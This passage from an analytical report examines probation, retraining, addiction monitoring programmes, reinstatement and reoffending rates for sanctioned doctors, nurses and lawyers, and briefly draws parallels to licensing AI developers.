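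Boards had ordered courses for 27% of the doctors who were sanctioned again and 40% of those who weren't. Working backwards from those figures, about 27% of the doctors who had to retrain were sanctioned again, against about 40% of the rest. Arnhart and colleagues used logistic regression to allow for several differences between the doctors and found an odds ratio of 0.597, meaning the odds of a further sanction were about 40% lower for doctors who had to retrain. A gap that size in a sample this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

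Selection is a much better explanation. Boards presumably prefer to assign courses to doctors who seem willing to learn. A board member who has watched a doctor answer questions for an hour knows things that a regression on age and specialty can't capture. Retraining may well help, but the true effect is probably smaller than the study's estimate.

*Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* (2022) describes how PBI Education, which sells remedial courses on ethics, professionalism and boundaries, tracked 210 California clinicians for six to eleven years after they passed. Six (2.9%) repeated the misconduct that had sent them there, and 14 (6.7%) did something else wrong, such as breaking a term of their probation. Another 28 came back to their regulator's attention for other reasons, including surrendering a licence. These rates may understate reoffending, because PBI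 left out everyone who failed a course, and a clinician who surrenders a licence has little chance to reoffend.

The article acknowledges that good results can't be credited to the course alone, because boards nearly always order it together with supervision, therapy or other conditions. It proposes better tracking but rejects a direct comparison between clinicians who take a course and those who don't, arguing that sending people back untrained would endanger the public. That objection seems too hasty, since boards did not require courses for 64% of the doctors in Arnhart and colleagues' sample. A board could learn a good deal by randomly assigning courses in cases where it was unsure whether to require one.

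The same bundling makes it hard to tell what practice monitoring achieves. In principle, a reviewer who reads charts can spot a wrong diagnosis or a missing examination, so monitoring suits a doctor whose skills have slipped better than one who fabricates charts.

Whether retraining makes sense depends on whether ignorance was the problem. In 2021 the Tennessee board barred Brittany Cook from eye surgery after a hospital suspended her privileges over a high rate of complications. To return to surgery, she would have to complete a one-year fellowship and an outside assessment of her competence. These conditions fit the problem closely. The state's nursing board ordered courses for Christina Collins, a nurse who had prescribed one patient enough controlled drugs to require taking 51 pills a day and had tripled another patient's morphine after an overdose. The board did not restrict her prescribing.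 A nurse should already know that such prescribing is dangerous, so ignorance was probably not the problem.

### Limits on prescribing, chaperones and audits

Some conditions are meant to remove the opportunity for misconduct without trying to change the practitioner's character. A limit on prescribing is the clearest case. It is fairly easy to check, because states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and Tennessee's was part of the evidence against Jones. But these databases record the name on the prescription, which may not be that of the person who wrote it.

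Chaperones are the most disputed condition. A board that receives credible complaints of sexual misconduct may let the doctor keep seeing patients if a third person is in the room. Critics object that the chaperone may work for the doctor, may lack a clear view, may not know what a proper examination looks like, and may leave the room. Patients often don't learn why the chaperone is there, so they can't make an informed choice about whether to see another doctor. It is also odd to judge a doctor fit to see patients if he needs a witness to stop him assaulting them.

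In 2017 the legal scholar Ron Paterson reviewed the use of chaperones for Australia's medical regulators and recommended that they stop relying on chaperones while investigating sexual misconduct. The regulators agreed and turned to stronger restrictions, such as suspension or bans on treating patients of one sex. Such a ban may leave patients of the other sex at risk, as the male patient's complaint against Philip Leonard in Texas suggests.

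Lawyers who mishandle clients' money may have to accept audits of the trust accounts where they hold it. The auditor compares the bank balance with the total owed to each client. Evidence on how well these audits prevent later theft is scarce, but they have an obvious advantage over chaperones because the bank produces its own records. The lawyer would have to forge a statement to hide a shortfall, and nobody has to judge the lawyer's sincerity. However, the auditor can find a shortfall only after it has occurred, when the money may already be gone.

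### Treatment with testing

Physician health programmes have the most encouraging results of any condition placed on practice. A doctor with an addiction signs a contract, gets treatment from another provider, and is then monitored by the programme for about five years. If all goes well, the programme reports nothing further and the doctor keeps their licence.

In *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians treated for substance use disorders*, McLellan, Skipper and colleagues (2008) followed 904 doctors who entered 16 state programmes between 1995 and 2001. Most began with residential treatment, averaging 72 days, and could return to supervised work after about six months. They had to phone in every working day to find out whether they had been picked for a random test. They were tested four times a month at first and later once or twice a month, typically for 20 substances and usually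 under direct observation. Monitors also visited their workplaces unannounced.

The study lost track of 102 doctors who moved away. Of the remaining 802:

- 647 (81%) completed their contracts or had them extended, and 155 failed to complete them
- 126 of those 647 (19%) tested positive at least once, and 33 of the 126 did so again
- 631 (79%) were licensed and working five years after they started
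- 87 (11%) had lost their licences, 30 had died, and the rest had retired or could not be traced

Those are good results for addiction, where 40–60% of ordinary patients relapse within six months of finishing treatment. But the 19% leaves out everyone who dropped out, so the results are slightly worse than they look. Of the 904 doctors who started, 521 (58%) are known to have stayed in monitoring without a positive test. The true figure is probably higher, because most of the doctors who moved were in good standing, though 24 of them left without telling anyone. The 16 programmes were also the ones with good electronic records, and may have been better run than average.

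Patient safety is harder to judge. Of the 159 positive tests and repeats, ten involved doctors who were on duty or on call, and the files record one case of harm to a patient. McLellan and colleagues acknowledge that less obvious harm would not have appeared in the files.

Later research has mostly added more studies of the same kind. *Success Rates of Monitoring for Healthcare Professionals with a Substance Use Disorder* (Geuijen, van den Broek and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies and found that 72% of participants stayed abstinent and 77% were still working at follow-up. The largest study had 904 participants, so it is almost certainly McLellan and colleagues'. Programmes that began monitoring after treatment reported 79% abstinence. Those that began at the start of treatment reported markedly lower rates, presumably because their figures included people who dropped out.

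None of the 29 studies had a control group that could show what would have happened without monitoring. Doctors have more to lose than most patients, and many can afford treatment costing up to $40,000, so they might do better anywhere. Geuijen and colleagues also found signs that studies with poor results had gone unpublished. Results for nurses can look weaker. In Oregon's programme, which 561 nurses used between 2010 and 2019, 61.5% completed it, according to *Are “Alternative to Discipline” Programs for Nurses With Alcohol and Other Drug Challenges Relevant to Global Contexts?*

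A licensing board, hospital or other body had formally required 55% of McLellan and colleagues' doctors to enter a programme, and families, colleagues or employers had put pressure on the others. Some doctors may not have had an addiction. More than two-thirds of the studies that Geuijen and colleagues reviewed did not explain how the doctors were diagnosed, and a doctor who was never addicted will count as a success. Pressure may also do harm. Six doctors in the 2008 study killed themselves while in a programme, and without a control group nobody can tell whether the programmes raised or lowered that risk. *Coerced addiction treatment*, a review of addiction treatment in general, argues that the evidence for compulsion is weak and that researchers have neglected its possible harms.

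Some countries rely less on pressure. The UK's programme for doctors has no formal link to the regulator, and in several European programmes between 45% and 75% of participants refer themselves. American programmes have tried to get some of the same benefit by responding leniently to a first relapse. Only 42% of them reported it to a licensing board, hospital or similar body, while most increased treatment or testing. McLellan and colleagues defend this approach because doctors may not report an addicted colleague if doing so is certain to ruin them, but it means that a board may not know about a relapse that others already know about.

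On balance, the programmes probably help. Frequent random tests with a career at stake are a plausible way to keep people sober, and three-quarters of those who failed a test once did not test positive again. But this evidence is about addiction, where a laboratory can detect a relapse within days, so we can infer little from it about probation for fraud or sexual misconduct.

### The Lapaglia case

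The case of Michael Lapaglia, the Tennessee doctor whom Allensworth and her co-author compared with Katie McAllister, shows what can happen when a board treats the wrong problem. Supervisors in North Carolina had reported him for an inappropriate personal relationship with a sixteen-year-old hospital patient, and he let his licence there lapse without answering the board. In 2010, while working in a Tennessee hospital, he sedated and paralysed a drug suspect to search the man's rectum for the police, who had no warrant. A federal appeals court later ruled the search illegal.

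In 2013 police found 45 jars of marijuana and a sales ledger in his home, according to the television station WCNC. In March 2014 he gave up his DEA registration, which he needed to prescribe controlled drugs. That November the Tennessee board put him on probation and required treatment for his addiction to sedatives. Accounts differ on whether he lost the registration because of the criminal case or the board's order, but he did not have it while on probation.

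For some time this appeared to work, and in February 2018 a state court dismissed the drug charges against Lapaglia because he had stayed out of trouble. The next month he was writing prescriptions for controlled drugs under another doctor's registration. He also set up a practice with a second doctor, Charles Brooks, who signed blank prescription sheets for him. Lapaglia saw customers at home or in a McDonald's car park and charged them $300 a month in cash. When the signed sheets ran out, he forged Brooks's signature.

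Without the registration, Lapaglia could not prescribe in his own name, but he still had a medical licence, people who wanted drugs, and a colleague willing to sign prescriptions. The Tennessee Medical Foundation was overseeing his recovery from addiction, but a clean drug test would not have revealed what he was selling. The foundation withdrew its support in December 2018, about two weeks after he pleaded guilty to two federal felonies. The board suspended him in January 2019.

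Three board members heard Lapaglia's case that July. One, the physician Stephen Loyd, was on his second day in the job and had received two hours of orientation. "I saw someone who has a good heart," he said. Nobody told the panel about the teenage patient or the illegal search, but it did hear some points in Lapaglia's favour, including that he had testified truthfully against Brooks.

The panel put him back on probation for at least five years, with lifetime monitoring by the foundation, quarterly reports, and courses on prescribing, boundaries and chronic pain. Allensworth and her co-author say this left him with fewer restrictions than before. That is fair on the most important point, since the board's minutes list no limit on his prescribing. The monitoring was heavier, but it again focused mainly on his addiction.

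By 2020 Lapaglia was running a private practice that offered COVID-19 tests. State officials alleged that he used a type of test that could not clear patients with symptoms, and that he recorded a physical examination he had not performed. They also said he had avoided a drug test by giving a parole officer a fake positive COVID result. When he later took the drug test, he failed it. In May 2021 a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison for the 2018 offences (HHS OIG, *Medical Doctor Sentenced For Drug Trafficking And Health Care Fraud Offenses*, 2021). In July the board revoked his licence for at least three years, with his agreement.

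Tennessee had by then changed its law. Since May 2021, its health boards have had to revoke a practitioner's licence automatically after a conviction for certain drug or sexual offences. Under that rule, a panel would not have had to judge Lapaglia's character. The rule will sometimes end the career of someone who would have reformed, but it protects against lenient decisions by boards that have heard only some of the facts.

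### When probation is suited

Probation is most likely to work when the cause of the problem is known and can be corrected, as with a doctor whose mistakes began with an addiction or a surgeon with a measurable gap in technique. It is less likely to work for someone who uses a licence to make money illegally or to get access to victims, because the cause is what that person wants, and they mostly learn from a restriction which route to avoid.

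Probation also needs conditions that an outsider can check, such as a laboratory result or a bank balance rather than "better judgement". The check has to cover the misconduct itself, which the drug tests in Lapaglia's case did not.

The monitor should not depend on the person being monitored, as a chaperone on the doctor's payroll does. A physician health programme is more independent, but it has a stake in its participants' recovery and may be slow to report them. Who pays the monitor matters less than who can dismiss it and who sees its reports first. Dependence becomes a bigger problem when a large company hires its own monitor.

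A checkable condition for an AI developer might require an outside laboratory to test each new model before release. An instruction to improve its safety culture would be hard to check, like telling a doctor to show better judgement. A developer might also get round a narrow ban, as Lapaglia did. If it could not release one model, it might release a near-copy under another name or supply the model through a partner, so the condition would have to cover the dangerous capability wherever it appeared. Probation would be a poor response to a developer that had lied to its regulator, unless the monitor could inspect the models and test records directly, because most of the other conditions would rely on the developer's own reports.

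## Reinstatement: how a lost licence is regained

In 2021 Tennessee revoked Michael Lapaglia's licence for at least three years. Most revocations likewise allow the practitioner to seek the licence back, through a process called reinstatement or readmission for US lawyers and restoration for UK doctors. After any waiting period, the practitioner has to apply and persuade the licensing body that they are fit to practise.

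### Who has to prove what

A licensing body must prove its allegations in a disciplinary case, but a practitioner who later asks to return bears the burden of proof. The American Bar Association's *Rule 18* (2020), part of a model code that states can adopt for disciplining lawyers, requires disciplinary counsel to prove misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", which is stricter than "more likely than not" but looser than the criminal standard. A lawyer seeking reinstatement must meet the same standard.

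The reversal matters most when the evidence is mixed. If a panel thinks it about as likely as not that a lawyer stole from a client, the lawyer keeps the licence. But if the panel is equally unsure whether a disbarred lawyer would now handle clients' money honestly, it refuses reinstatement.

The applicant also has to prove something harder than disciplinary counsel usually does. Counsel can use bank records and witnesses to prove a past event, such as a theft, but no document can settle what kind of person the applicant is now or how they will behave in future.

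This seems fair on the whole. The licensing body has already found that the person did something seriously wrong, and patients or clients will suffer if it reinstates that person by mistake. The applicant also knows far more than anyone else about what they have done since. That last reason would apply strongly to an AI developer, which would hold most of the test results and internal records that a licensing body needed to see.

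### How UK doctors return

Under section 41 of the Medical Act 1983, a doctor erased from the medical register must wait five years before applying to be restored, and can then apply once every 12 months. The tribunal must refuse unless the doctor's evidence satisfies it. After a second refusal, it can indefinitely suspend the doctor's right to apply, and the doctor must wait three years before asking for a review of that suspension. A tribunal imposed this suspension on Rinku Sengupta in January 2022, when it refused her third application (Linden, 2023, *Sengupta v General Medical Council*).

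The five-year minimum dates from August 2000. Before that, some doctors returned after as little as ten months, which was causing alarm by the late 1990s. *The outcome of applications for restoration to the Medical Register* (Milroy, David and Ellson, 2020) describes how tribunals now decide. A tribunal takes the original findings as settled and considers whether the doctor understands what went wrong ("insight"), what they have done to fix it ("remediation"), and whether their skills are up to date. It can order an assessment of the doctor's performance, health or English. If satisfied on these points, it then asks whether the doctor's return would be consistent with protecting patients, maintaining public confidence and upholding professional standards. Under official guidance, restoration will generally be wrong after certain offences, including murder, rape and blackmail, however much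 the doctor has changed.

A doctor could therefore be safe and still be refused reinstatement to protect public confidence. Shekhar Chandra, a junior doctor in psychiatry, lost his registration in 2008 over a sexual relationship with a patient he knew to be vulnerable. As 2 Hare Court's *GMC v Chandra [2018] EWCA Civ 1898* (2018) recounts, he lied about it at his hearing and during an unsuccessful appeal. By the time he applied to return in August 2016, he admitted what he had done. The tribunal restored him because it thought he was remorseful, had developed insight and posed a low risk to patients, according to Fieldfisher's *General Medical Council v Chandra [2018] EWCA Civ 1898*.

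The GMC appealed. It lost in the High Court but won in the Court of Appeal, which held that the tribunal had not given proper weight to the wider objective of protecting the public, including its confidence in doctors. According to the law-report summary quoted in *People can and do change (Part 3)* (Chun, 2018), the court set a lower standard than the one for solicitors, who have to show exceptional circumstances. The case went back to the tribunal, which considered public confidence properly and still restored Chandra.

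UK tribunals cannot attach conditions when they restore a doctor, so a tribunal that thinks someone would probably be safe under supervision must either grant unrestricted registration or refuse. The rule is odd, since a doctor who has been away for at least five years is an obvious candidate for supervision. It also makes the applicant's task harder, because an erased doctor cannot practise in the UK and so has little chance to show that their skills are current. Some try to show this by observing colleagues at work, and others by practising abroad.

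Other UK health professions handle restoration differently. The Health and Care Professions Tribunal Service's *Restoration to the Register* (2025) lets panels impose conditions of practice on people they restore. Anyone returning after being struck off must also complete 60 days of professional updating, so that they don't get easier treatment than a colleague returning from a career break.

The GMC has stronger rights than doctors to challenge a tribunal's decision on restoration. It can appeal against a decision to restore, and the Professional Standards Authority can refer one to the High Court. The Authority has also challenged the return of a dentist imprisoned for conspiracy to defraud, in *Professional Standards Authority for Health And Social Care v General Dental Council*. A doctor who is refused restoration has no statutory right of appeal and can only seek judicial review, in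 which a court examines whether the decision was lawful but does not decide the application afresh. The GMC rarely appeals. It challenged five tribunal decisions of any kind in 2025, all involving alleged sexual misconduct, according to Chambers and Partners' *GMC v Anjum*.

### How American lawyers return

Rule 25 of the American Bar Association's model code covers lawyers returning from disbarment or from a suspension of more than six months. A disbarred lawyer must wait five years and then show, among other things, that they obeyed earlier disciplinary orders, recognise how serious the misconduct was, have the honesty to practise and have kept up with the law.

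States adapt the model. The Maine Bar Rules' *Rule 29 Reinstatement after disciplinary suspension for more than six months* requires a court that refuses a petition to publish its grounds, and normally bars the lawyer from petitioning again for a year. The D.C. Bar's *Reinstatement Instructions* (2026) require petitioners to address the original misconduct, whether they recognise its seriousness, their conduct since, and their present character and competence.

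The minimum wait after disbarment is five years in Pennsylvania and North Carolina. Washington State lets a disbarred lawyer petition after five years but not return before six, under rules published by Washington Courts. *Coming Back to the Fold* (Lucero, 2016) explains that Colorado keeps disbarred lawyers out for at least eight years. A few states, including Ohio and Indiana, make disbarment permanent. Washington makes removal permanent only for its limited licence legal technicians, who are not lawyers but may do some legal work. It is hard to see why technicians should be considered less capable of reform than lawyers.

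American courts can often attach conditions to a lawyer's return. Louisiana's *Section 24 Reinstatement and readmission* lists probation, work under an experienced lawyer, practice limited to one area of law, monitoring of client accounts, and abstinence from drugs or alcohol. A Louisiana court can therefore readmit a lawyer it still has doubts about and find out early if it was wrong.

### Carl West's petition

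A Colorado case from 2016 shows how a licensing body weighs all this. Carl West had been suspended, not disbarred, but Colorado puts lawyers suspended for more than a year through much the same process. The Colorado Hearing Board's *Opinion and Decision Denying Reinstatement Under C.R.C.P. 251.29(e)* sets out his history. He had wrongly told a grieving client that he was entitled to a third of her husband's accident insurance, used cocaine, assaulted his wife, mishandled a client's $350, and driven while impaired. In 2014, while on probation, he missed two hearings in a client's child support case. He had not told the client about the second hearing, and the court changed the client's parenting responsibilities in his absence. The disciplinary judge activated the rest of a suspension that had been stayed since 2009.

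West had to prove three things by clear and convincing evidence, and failing on any one would sink his petition.

The board accepted his compliance with past orders despite two lapses, which it called technical violations. He had told clients about his suspension but had not used certified mail, which the rules required, and he had paid $91 in old costs only after filing his petition. A stricter board might have rejected the petition at this point, because the commentary to the American Bar Association's *Model Rules for Lawyer Disciplinary Enforcement* treats notifying clients as an absolute precondition for return.

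He also got through on competence. Nobody disputed it, and three lawyers, one of them his sister, praised his recent work.

The last requirement was rehabilitation, where Colorado looks for "an overwhelming change in his state of mind". West said at different points that he had overlooked details, misunderstood an agreement, felt overwhelmed, and "quit on" a difficult client. The board doubted his candour and thought he had not worked out why he kept getting into trouble. His plans also seemed too close to what he had done before. He wanted to work alone again, sharing an office with the same lawyer, and was relying on the discipline of Japanese martial arts, which he had already been practising when he committed the misconduct. He said his bipolar disorder was stable but brought nothing from a doctor to confirm it. The board refused to reinstate him and told him to wait two years.

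The board's decision was probably right. Its comparison between West's plans and his earlier working life is persuasive because it does not depend on whether he seemed sincere. Its complaint about his shifting explanations is weaker, because people often do things for several reasons at once, and his admission that he had walked out on a client because he was fed up may have been the most honest thing he said. West represented himself at the hearing, and a good lawyer would have helped him settle on one explanation beforehand, which might have made him look more candid.

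### How many come back

Milroy and colleagues read the decisions on every application they could find from UK doctors seeking to return to the medical register after being struck off, covering January 2012 to June 2020. Tribunals granted 23 of the 76 applications (30%). The successful doctors had typically been off the register for eight years. First applications seem to have had the best chance, with 19 of 56 granted (34%), compared with four of 20 repeat applications (20%). In five cases the tribunal also suspended the doctor's right to apply again.

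Tribunals gave lack of insight as a reason in 51 of the 53 refusals, lack of remediation in 42, and out-of-date skills in 13. They cited the exceptional seriousness of the original misconduct only once, as a contributory reason.

Applicants with a history of dishonesty succeeded about as often as applicants overall. Dishonesty lay behind 16 of the 23 successful applications and 39 of the 53 unsuccessful ones, a success rate of 29%, compared with 30% for all applications. It may be a greater obstacle for American lawyers. The ABA Journal's *Rough Road to Reinstatement* describes return as nearly impossible after rank dishonesty or a serious felony. However, comparable figures for disbarred lawyers are scarce, so this is mostly the impression of people who work on such cases.

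Some of the study's subgroup figures do not add up. Its own counts of successes and refusals give these rates:

| Applicants | Success rate as published | Success rate from the study's own counts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the UK | 14 of 29 (48%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |
| Trained elsewhere | 9 of 37 (24%) | 9 of 45 (20%) |
| With a lawyer | 16 of 29 (55%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Without a lawyer | 7 of 29 (24%) | 7 of 44 (16%) |

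The corrected figures make the advantage of having a lawyer look larger. The study also omits sexual misconduct from its list of reasons for erasure among the successful applicants, but later mentions four of them whose cases involved it. None of this affects the overall total of 23 out of 76.

An earlier history of the GMC found that 247 of the 595 doctors erased between 1858 and 1990 had returned, or 42%. That figure can't be compared directly with the recent 30% success rate, because it is a share of all erased doctors and the 30% is a share of applications. About 636 doctors were struck off between 2012 and 2019, nearly 30 for each one restored. That ratio is not quite a return rate, because most doctors restored in those years had lost their registration earlier, when erasures may have been less common. Even so, the share who eventually return must have fallen far below 42%.

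This is mainly because most erased doctors never apply. Some have presumably retired, moved abroad or found other work, and others may not be able to afford to apply. Erased doctors usually can't get the free representation that doctors on the register can get through a medical defence organisation.

### Real change and rehearsed remorse

Tribunals have reason to care about insight, because a doctor who doesn't think they did anything wrong has no reason to act differently next time. But an applicant knows that the tribunal wants to hear remorse, and has at least five years to practise expressing it. The legal scholar Paula Case, whom Milroy and colleagues quote, calls the result a "contrived exchange of remorse, insight and remediation" and thinks this "redemption model" may be a sham.

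The study cannot show whether she is right. Tribunals cited lack of insight in nearly every refusal, but this shows only what they say they look for. Testing whether they can recognise insight would require following the doctors they reinstated and comparing them with similar doctors they refused. At least one tribunal seems to have got it wrong, since one doctor in the study returned after a criminal conviction and was later erased a second time for dishonesty. Katie McAllister's first tribunal also credited her with insight she did not have.

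The effect of having a lawyer gives Case's argument some support. Milroy and colleagues suspect that lawyers help most by advising doctors two or three years ahead on what evidence to collect. That advice might produce real change by leading a doctor to take a useful course or find a mentor. It might also teach the doctor what to say. Doctors who can pay for a lawyer may differ from the rest in other ways too, and 76 applications are too few to separate these explanations.

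Bruce Green and Jane Campbell Moriarty argue in *Rehabilitating Lawyers* (2012) that American courts still treat moral character as a stable trait that reliably predicts honesty, and have paid too little attention to research on it in psychology and related sciences. If honesty depends a good deal on circumstances, even a perfectly accurate reading of an applicant's remorse would help a tribunal predict future conduct less than it hopes. The tribunal would do better to ask what pressures the applicant will face on returning, as the Colorado board did when it looked at West's plan to practise alone.

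Asking applicants to show insight also disadvantages anyone who was wrongly removed. Because a restoration panel can't reopen the original findings, an innocent applicant has to either confess to something they did not do or risk looking unrepentant. The Health and Care Professions Tribunal Service tells panels that an attempt to dispute the findings may indicate a lack of insight. However, its panels can review a striking-off order at any time if relevant new evidence emerges.

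Tribunals can rely less on what applicants say about themselves. Four of the doctors who returned in the UK study first had to pass an assessment of their professional performance. Under the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules*, lawyers who blame their misconduct on a mental disorder get credit for being able to manage it only if there is evidence from an independent professional whom both sides have accepted. Such evidence is harder to rehearse, but it is a better test of skills and health than of honesty.

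Sincerity would be an even worse test for an AI developer, because a company can hire people to write its apology. A licensing body could more usefully ask whether the conditions that led to the failure had changed, for example whether staff who wanted to delay a release could now do so, and then check the answer against internal records.

### Why leave a way back at all

Because real change is hard to identify, a licensing body can readmit the wrong person. Making every revocation permanent would prevent this. The usual argument against doing so is that people do change, and that the chance of returning gives them a reason to. Milroy and colleagues describe restoration as something for erased doctors to strive for. A practitioner who can never come back also has less to lose by fighting every allegation, hiding evidence or practising without a licence.

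The argument is plausible, but the UK rules make poor use of it. Few erased doctors apply to return, so the prospect can't be a strong motive for most of them. The rules also do little to reward early honesty. Chandra denied the misconduct through a hearing and an appeal, but he would have faced the same five-year minimum if he had admitted it at the start. A shorter wait for people who confess early and help the investigation would give them a better reason to cooperate, though some would confess only to shorten the wait.

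The length of the wait would matter even more for an AI developer. A company shut out for five years would probably lose its staff and customers and have no business left to license. If the licensing body wanted the developer to cooperate and repair the fault, it would have to accept an application as soon as the developer had evidence that the repair worked.

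## What happens after sanctioned practitioners return

Few practitioners return to practice after revocation, so most of the evidence on reoffending concerns people who kept their licences through a reprimand or probation, or regained them after a suspension. That evidence is thin. *Addressing Recidivism* (2022), an editorial, reports that North Carolina's medical board tried to find out whether its discipline for opioid prescribing had worked but concluded that its data collection was too inconsistent to support meaningful decisions.

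Published rates of reoffending range from about 3% to about half. Practitioners' conduct probably varies less than that, since researchers have defined recidivism differently and measured it over different periods.

### Three measures of reoffending

The most natural measure is the share of sanctioned practitioners who later receive another sanction. A licensing body needs this figure when deciding whether to let someone keep practising.

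The share of sanctioned practitioners who are sanctioned again is easy to confuse with the share of people sanctioned in a given year who already had a record. The second figure is retrospective, and a regulator can calculate it from a single year's cases.

A relative risk of ten means that people with a record are ten times as likely to offend over a given period as people without one.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a profession has 100,000 members, and 2,000 of them have an earlier sanction.

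| Members | Number | Sanctioned this year | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 98,000 | 98 | 0.1% |
| Earlier sanction | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |

The rate for clean records is realistic. Canadian regulators disciplined 606 doctors between 2000 and 2009, about 0.06–0.11% of doctors each year, according to *The Characteristics of Psychiatrists Disciplined by Professional Colleges in Canada*.

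People with a record are ten times as likely as others to be sanctioned during the year here, but 99% of them go the year without another sanction, and about 90% would go ten years without one if the risk stayed the same. They account for 20 of the year's 118 sanctions, or 17%. If the licensing body had expelled all 2,000 beforehand, it would have prevented those 20 cases and removed 1,980 people who were not going to be sanctioned that year.

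The backward-looking share also depends on how many people have a record. If 4,400 members had a record and everybody's risk stayed the same, the share would rise from 17% to 31%. A regulator might mistake that for a surge in repeat offending, even though nobody's conduct had changed.

Sam McCloud, a Minnesota lawyer who mostly defended people accused of drink-driving, practised for almost 50 years. Before he was disbarred, he had received eight private sanctions and four public ones, three of them suspensions, according to the Minnesota Office of Lawyers Professional Responsibility's *Public discipline in 2025*. In hindsight all twelve look like warnings, but to judge his risk after the second or third, the state would have needed to know how many lawyers with a similar record never get into trouble again. Counting the past sanctions of disbarred lawyers can't show this, because it leaves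 out everyone who was never disbarred.

### How many receive another sanction

Several American studies have tracked practitioners after they were sanctioned. Grant and Alfred (2007) used national data from medical boards, and *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* cites what appear to be their results alongside two studies of nurses. *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022) covers doctors and physician assistants in Washington State. For lawyers, the ABA Journal's *Using data, law prof finds many disciplined lawyers represent consumers* reports figures from a working paper by legal scholar Kyle Rozema. Arnhart and colleagues' study of retraining reports another rate for doctors.

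| Group | Share sanctioned again | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US doctors after a mild sanction | 9.7% | Grant and Alfred |
| US doctors after a medium or severe sanction | Over 20% | Grant and Alfred |
| US doctors in the five years after a first sanction | 35% | Arnhart and colleagues |
| Washington doctors and physician assistants, 2008–2020 | 6.8% | *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* |
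| US nurses over up to five years | 26.6% and 39% | *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* |
| US lawyers who were not disbarred | About half | ABA Journal |

In Grant and Alfred's figures, doctors who received heavy sanctions reoffended at about twice the rate of the others. A simpler explanation than the sanctions backfiring is that boards generally give heavier sanctions to doctors whose misconduct was worse and who are more likely to repeat it. Heavier sanctions also tend to come with conditions, which give the doctor more rules to break.

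In Washington, 66 of the 975 people disciplined during the 12-year period reoffended, or 6.8%. This is not a 12-year reoffending rate, because people disciplined later had less time to reoffend. Someone first disciplined in 2019 had about a year. Arnhart and colleagues tracked every doctor for five years, which probably explains part of the gap between 6.8% and their figure of 35%.

The Washington study also reports 1,011 disciplinary events, but if 975 people received one sanction each and 66 of them received at least one more, there should be at least 1,041. The study defines an event as a complaint or report that led to discipline, so it may have left out some cases that began when staff noticed a broken order, though this is a guess. The 6.8% is best treated as approximate.

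Rozema's figure of about half is the highest partly because his disciplinary records go back to 1990, which gives lawyers a long time to be disciplined again. The figure also excludes disbarred lawyers. The same working paper found that 4.4% of lawyers had a disciplinary record.

### Florida's hidden records

The most informative study of relative risk draws on a change to the Florida Bar's website. In August 2007 the Bar began showing each lawyer's discipline from the previous ten years on the lawyer's online profile, with links to the main documents in newer cases (LawNext, 2007). Records disappeared automatically once they were ten years old.

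*Hiding Lawyer Misconduct* (Rozema, 2025) examined a policy that hid lawyers' disciplinary records after ten years. Lawyers whose records had been hidden were ten times as likely to offend afterwards as lawyers with clean records. This group excluded the worst offenders, because only 65% of disciplined lawyers had their records hidden and the rest had lost their licences before the ten years were up. A sanction from a decade earlier therefore still strongly predicted misconduct, even among lawyers who had stayed in practice.

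Some of that gap may reflect the kind of work these lawyers do. Sole practitioners made up 30% of the profession in Rozema's national data but received 56% of public discipline, so they were about three times as likely to receive it as other lawyers. Sole practice can't explain a tenfold gap by itself, because even if every lawyer with a record practised alone and no other lawyer did, the gap would only be threefold. Field of practice could also contribute, as clients in a divorce or a criminal case may be quicker to complain than a company's legal department.

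Rozema also used the way the policy came into force to test whether hiding a lawyer's record changes their later conduct, and found no causal effect. Lawyers seem to have behaved neither better with a fresh start nor worse once new clients could no longer see the warning.

One likely reason is that few clients were checking disciplinary records. Allensworth argues in The Practice's *The Fallen Professional* (2026) that many people assume anyone with a licence has a fairly clean history, and don't know that they can check. The records may also have been poorly hidden. Under the plan described in Florida Bar News, the profile of a lawyer with older discipline would still direct visitors to email the bar about it.

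We can therefore infer little from the result about what would happen if a regulator kept discipline secret from the start, and nothing about whether the original sanction worked. The result does weaken one argument for deleting old records, that people need them gone to reform. Deletion deprives clients of useful information and, on this evidence, does not improve conduct.

### What distorts the numbers

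In Washington, 48% of later discipline was for failing to comply with an earlier order. People with clean records have no order to violate, so comparing sanctioned practitioners with them is partly unfair. Without those cases, Washington's rate of later discipline would fall from 6.8% to roughly 3.5%.

Some breaches of conditions are trivial. PBI Education, which sells remedial courses, came across a clinician who had missed a drug test because the laboratory closed early that day. But it also found that breaches could point to an underlying physical or mental illness, so ignoring them all would be a mistake. Since 2017, Washington has tried to prevent avoidable breaches by giving each disciplined practitioner a compliance officer, an introductory call and regular check-ins.

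Regulators may also give people with a record less benefit of the doubt. The Washington clinicians who reoffended had drawn an average of 3.2 complaints before their first sanction, which came an average of 7.3 years after a complaint. Their second sanction came a year and a half after the complaint that led to it. The 7.3 years probably runs from the first of several complaints, which would exaggerate the difference, but the commission still seems to have acted faster on clinicians it had already sanctioned.

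Like a sanctioned practitioner who returns to work, an AI developer on probation would probably show more violations than its rivals even if its models were no more dangerous, because it would file more reports and face more inspections. A licensing body would need to count missed deadlines separately from new safety failures before it called the developer a repeat offender.

Studies based on board records can also miss reoffending, because boards don't act on every problem that hospitals report. Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them* identified 5,887 doctors whose hospitals had reported restricting their privileges but against whom no medical board had reported any action. A study based on board records would count all of them as clean, which would make the clean group look safer than it is and exaggerate the relative risk of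 disciplined doctors. It would also count a disciplined doctor as a success if they later lost hospital privileges but no board sanctioned them again.

Reoffending rates also depend on how active a state's board is. The share of doctors who are disciplined by a board or pay a malpractice claim is four times as high in some states as in others, according to Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State*. A low reoffending rate may therefore come from a board that rarely sanctions doctors.

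Licensing bodies also remove some of the people most likely to reoffend, which lowers the reoffending rate among everyone they have sanctioned. None of the Washington repeat offenders first disciplined for sexual misconduct were later sanctioned for it again. This is weak evidence of rehabilitation, because there were only a handful of them, and three eventually had their licences suspended while two surrendered theirs. Of the four who practised alone, two were sanctioned again for breaking their orders and two for poor care.

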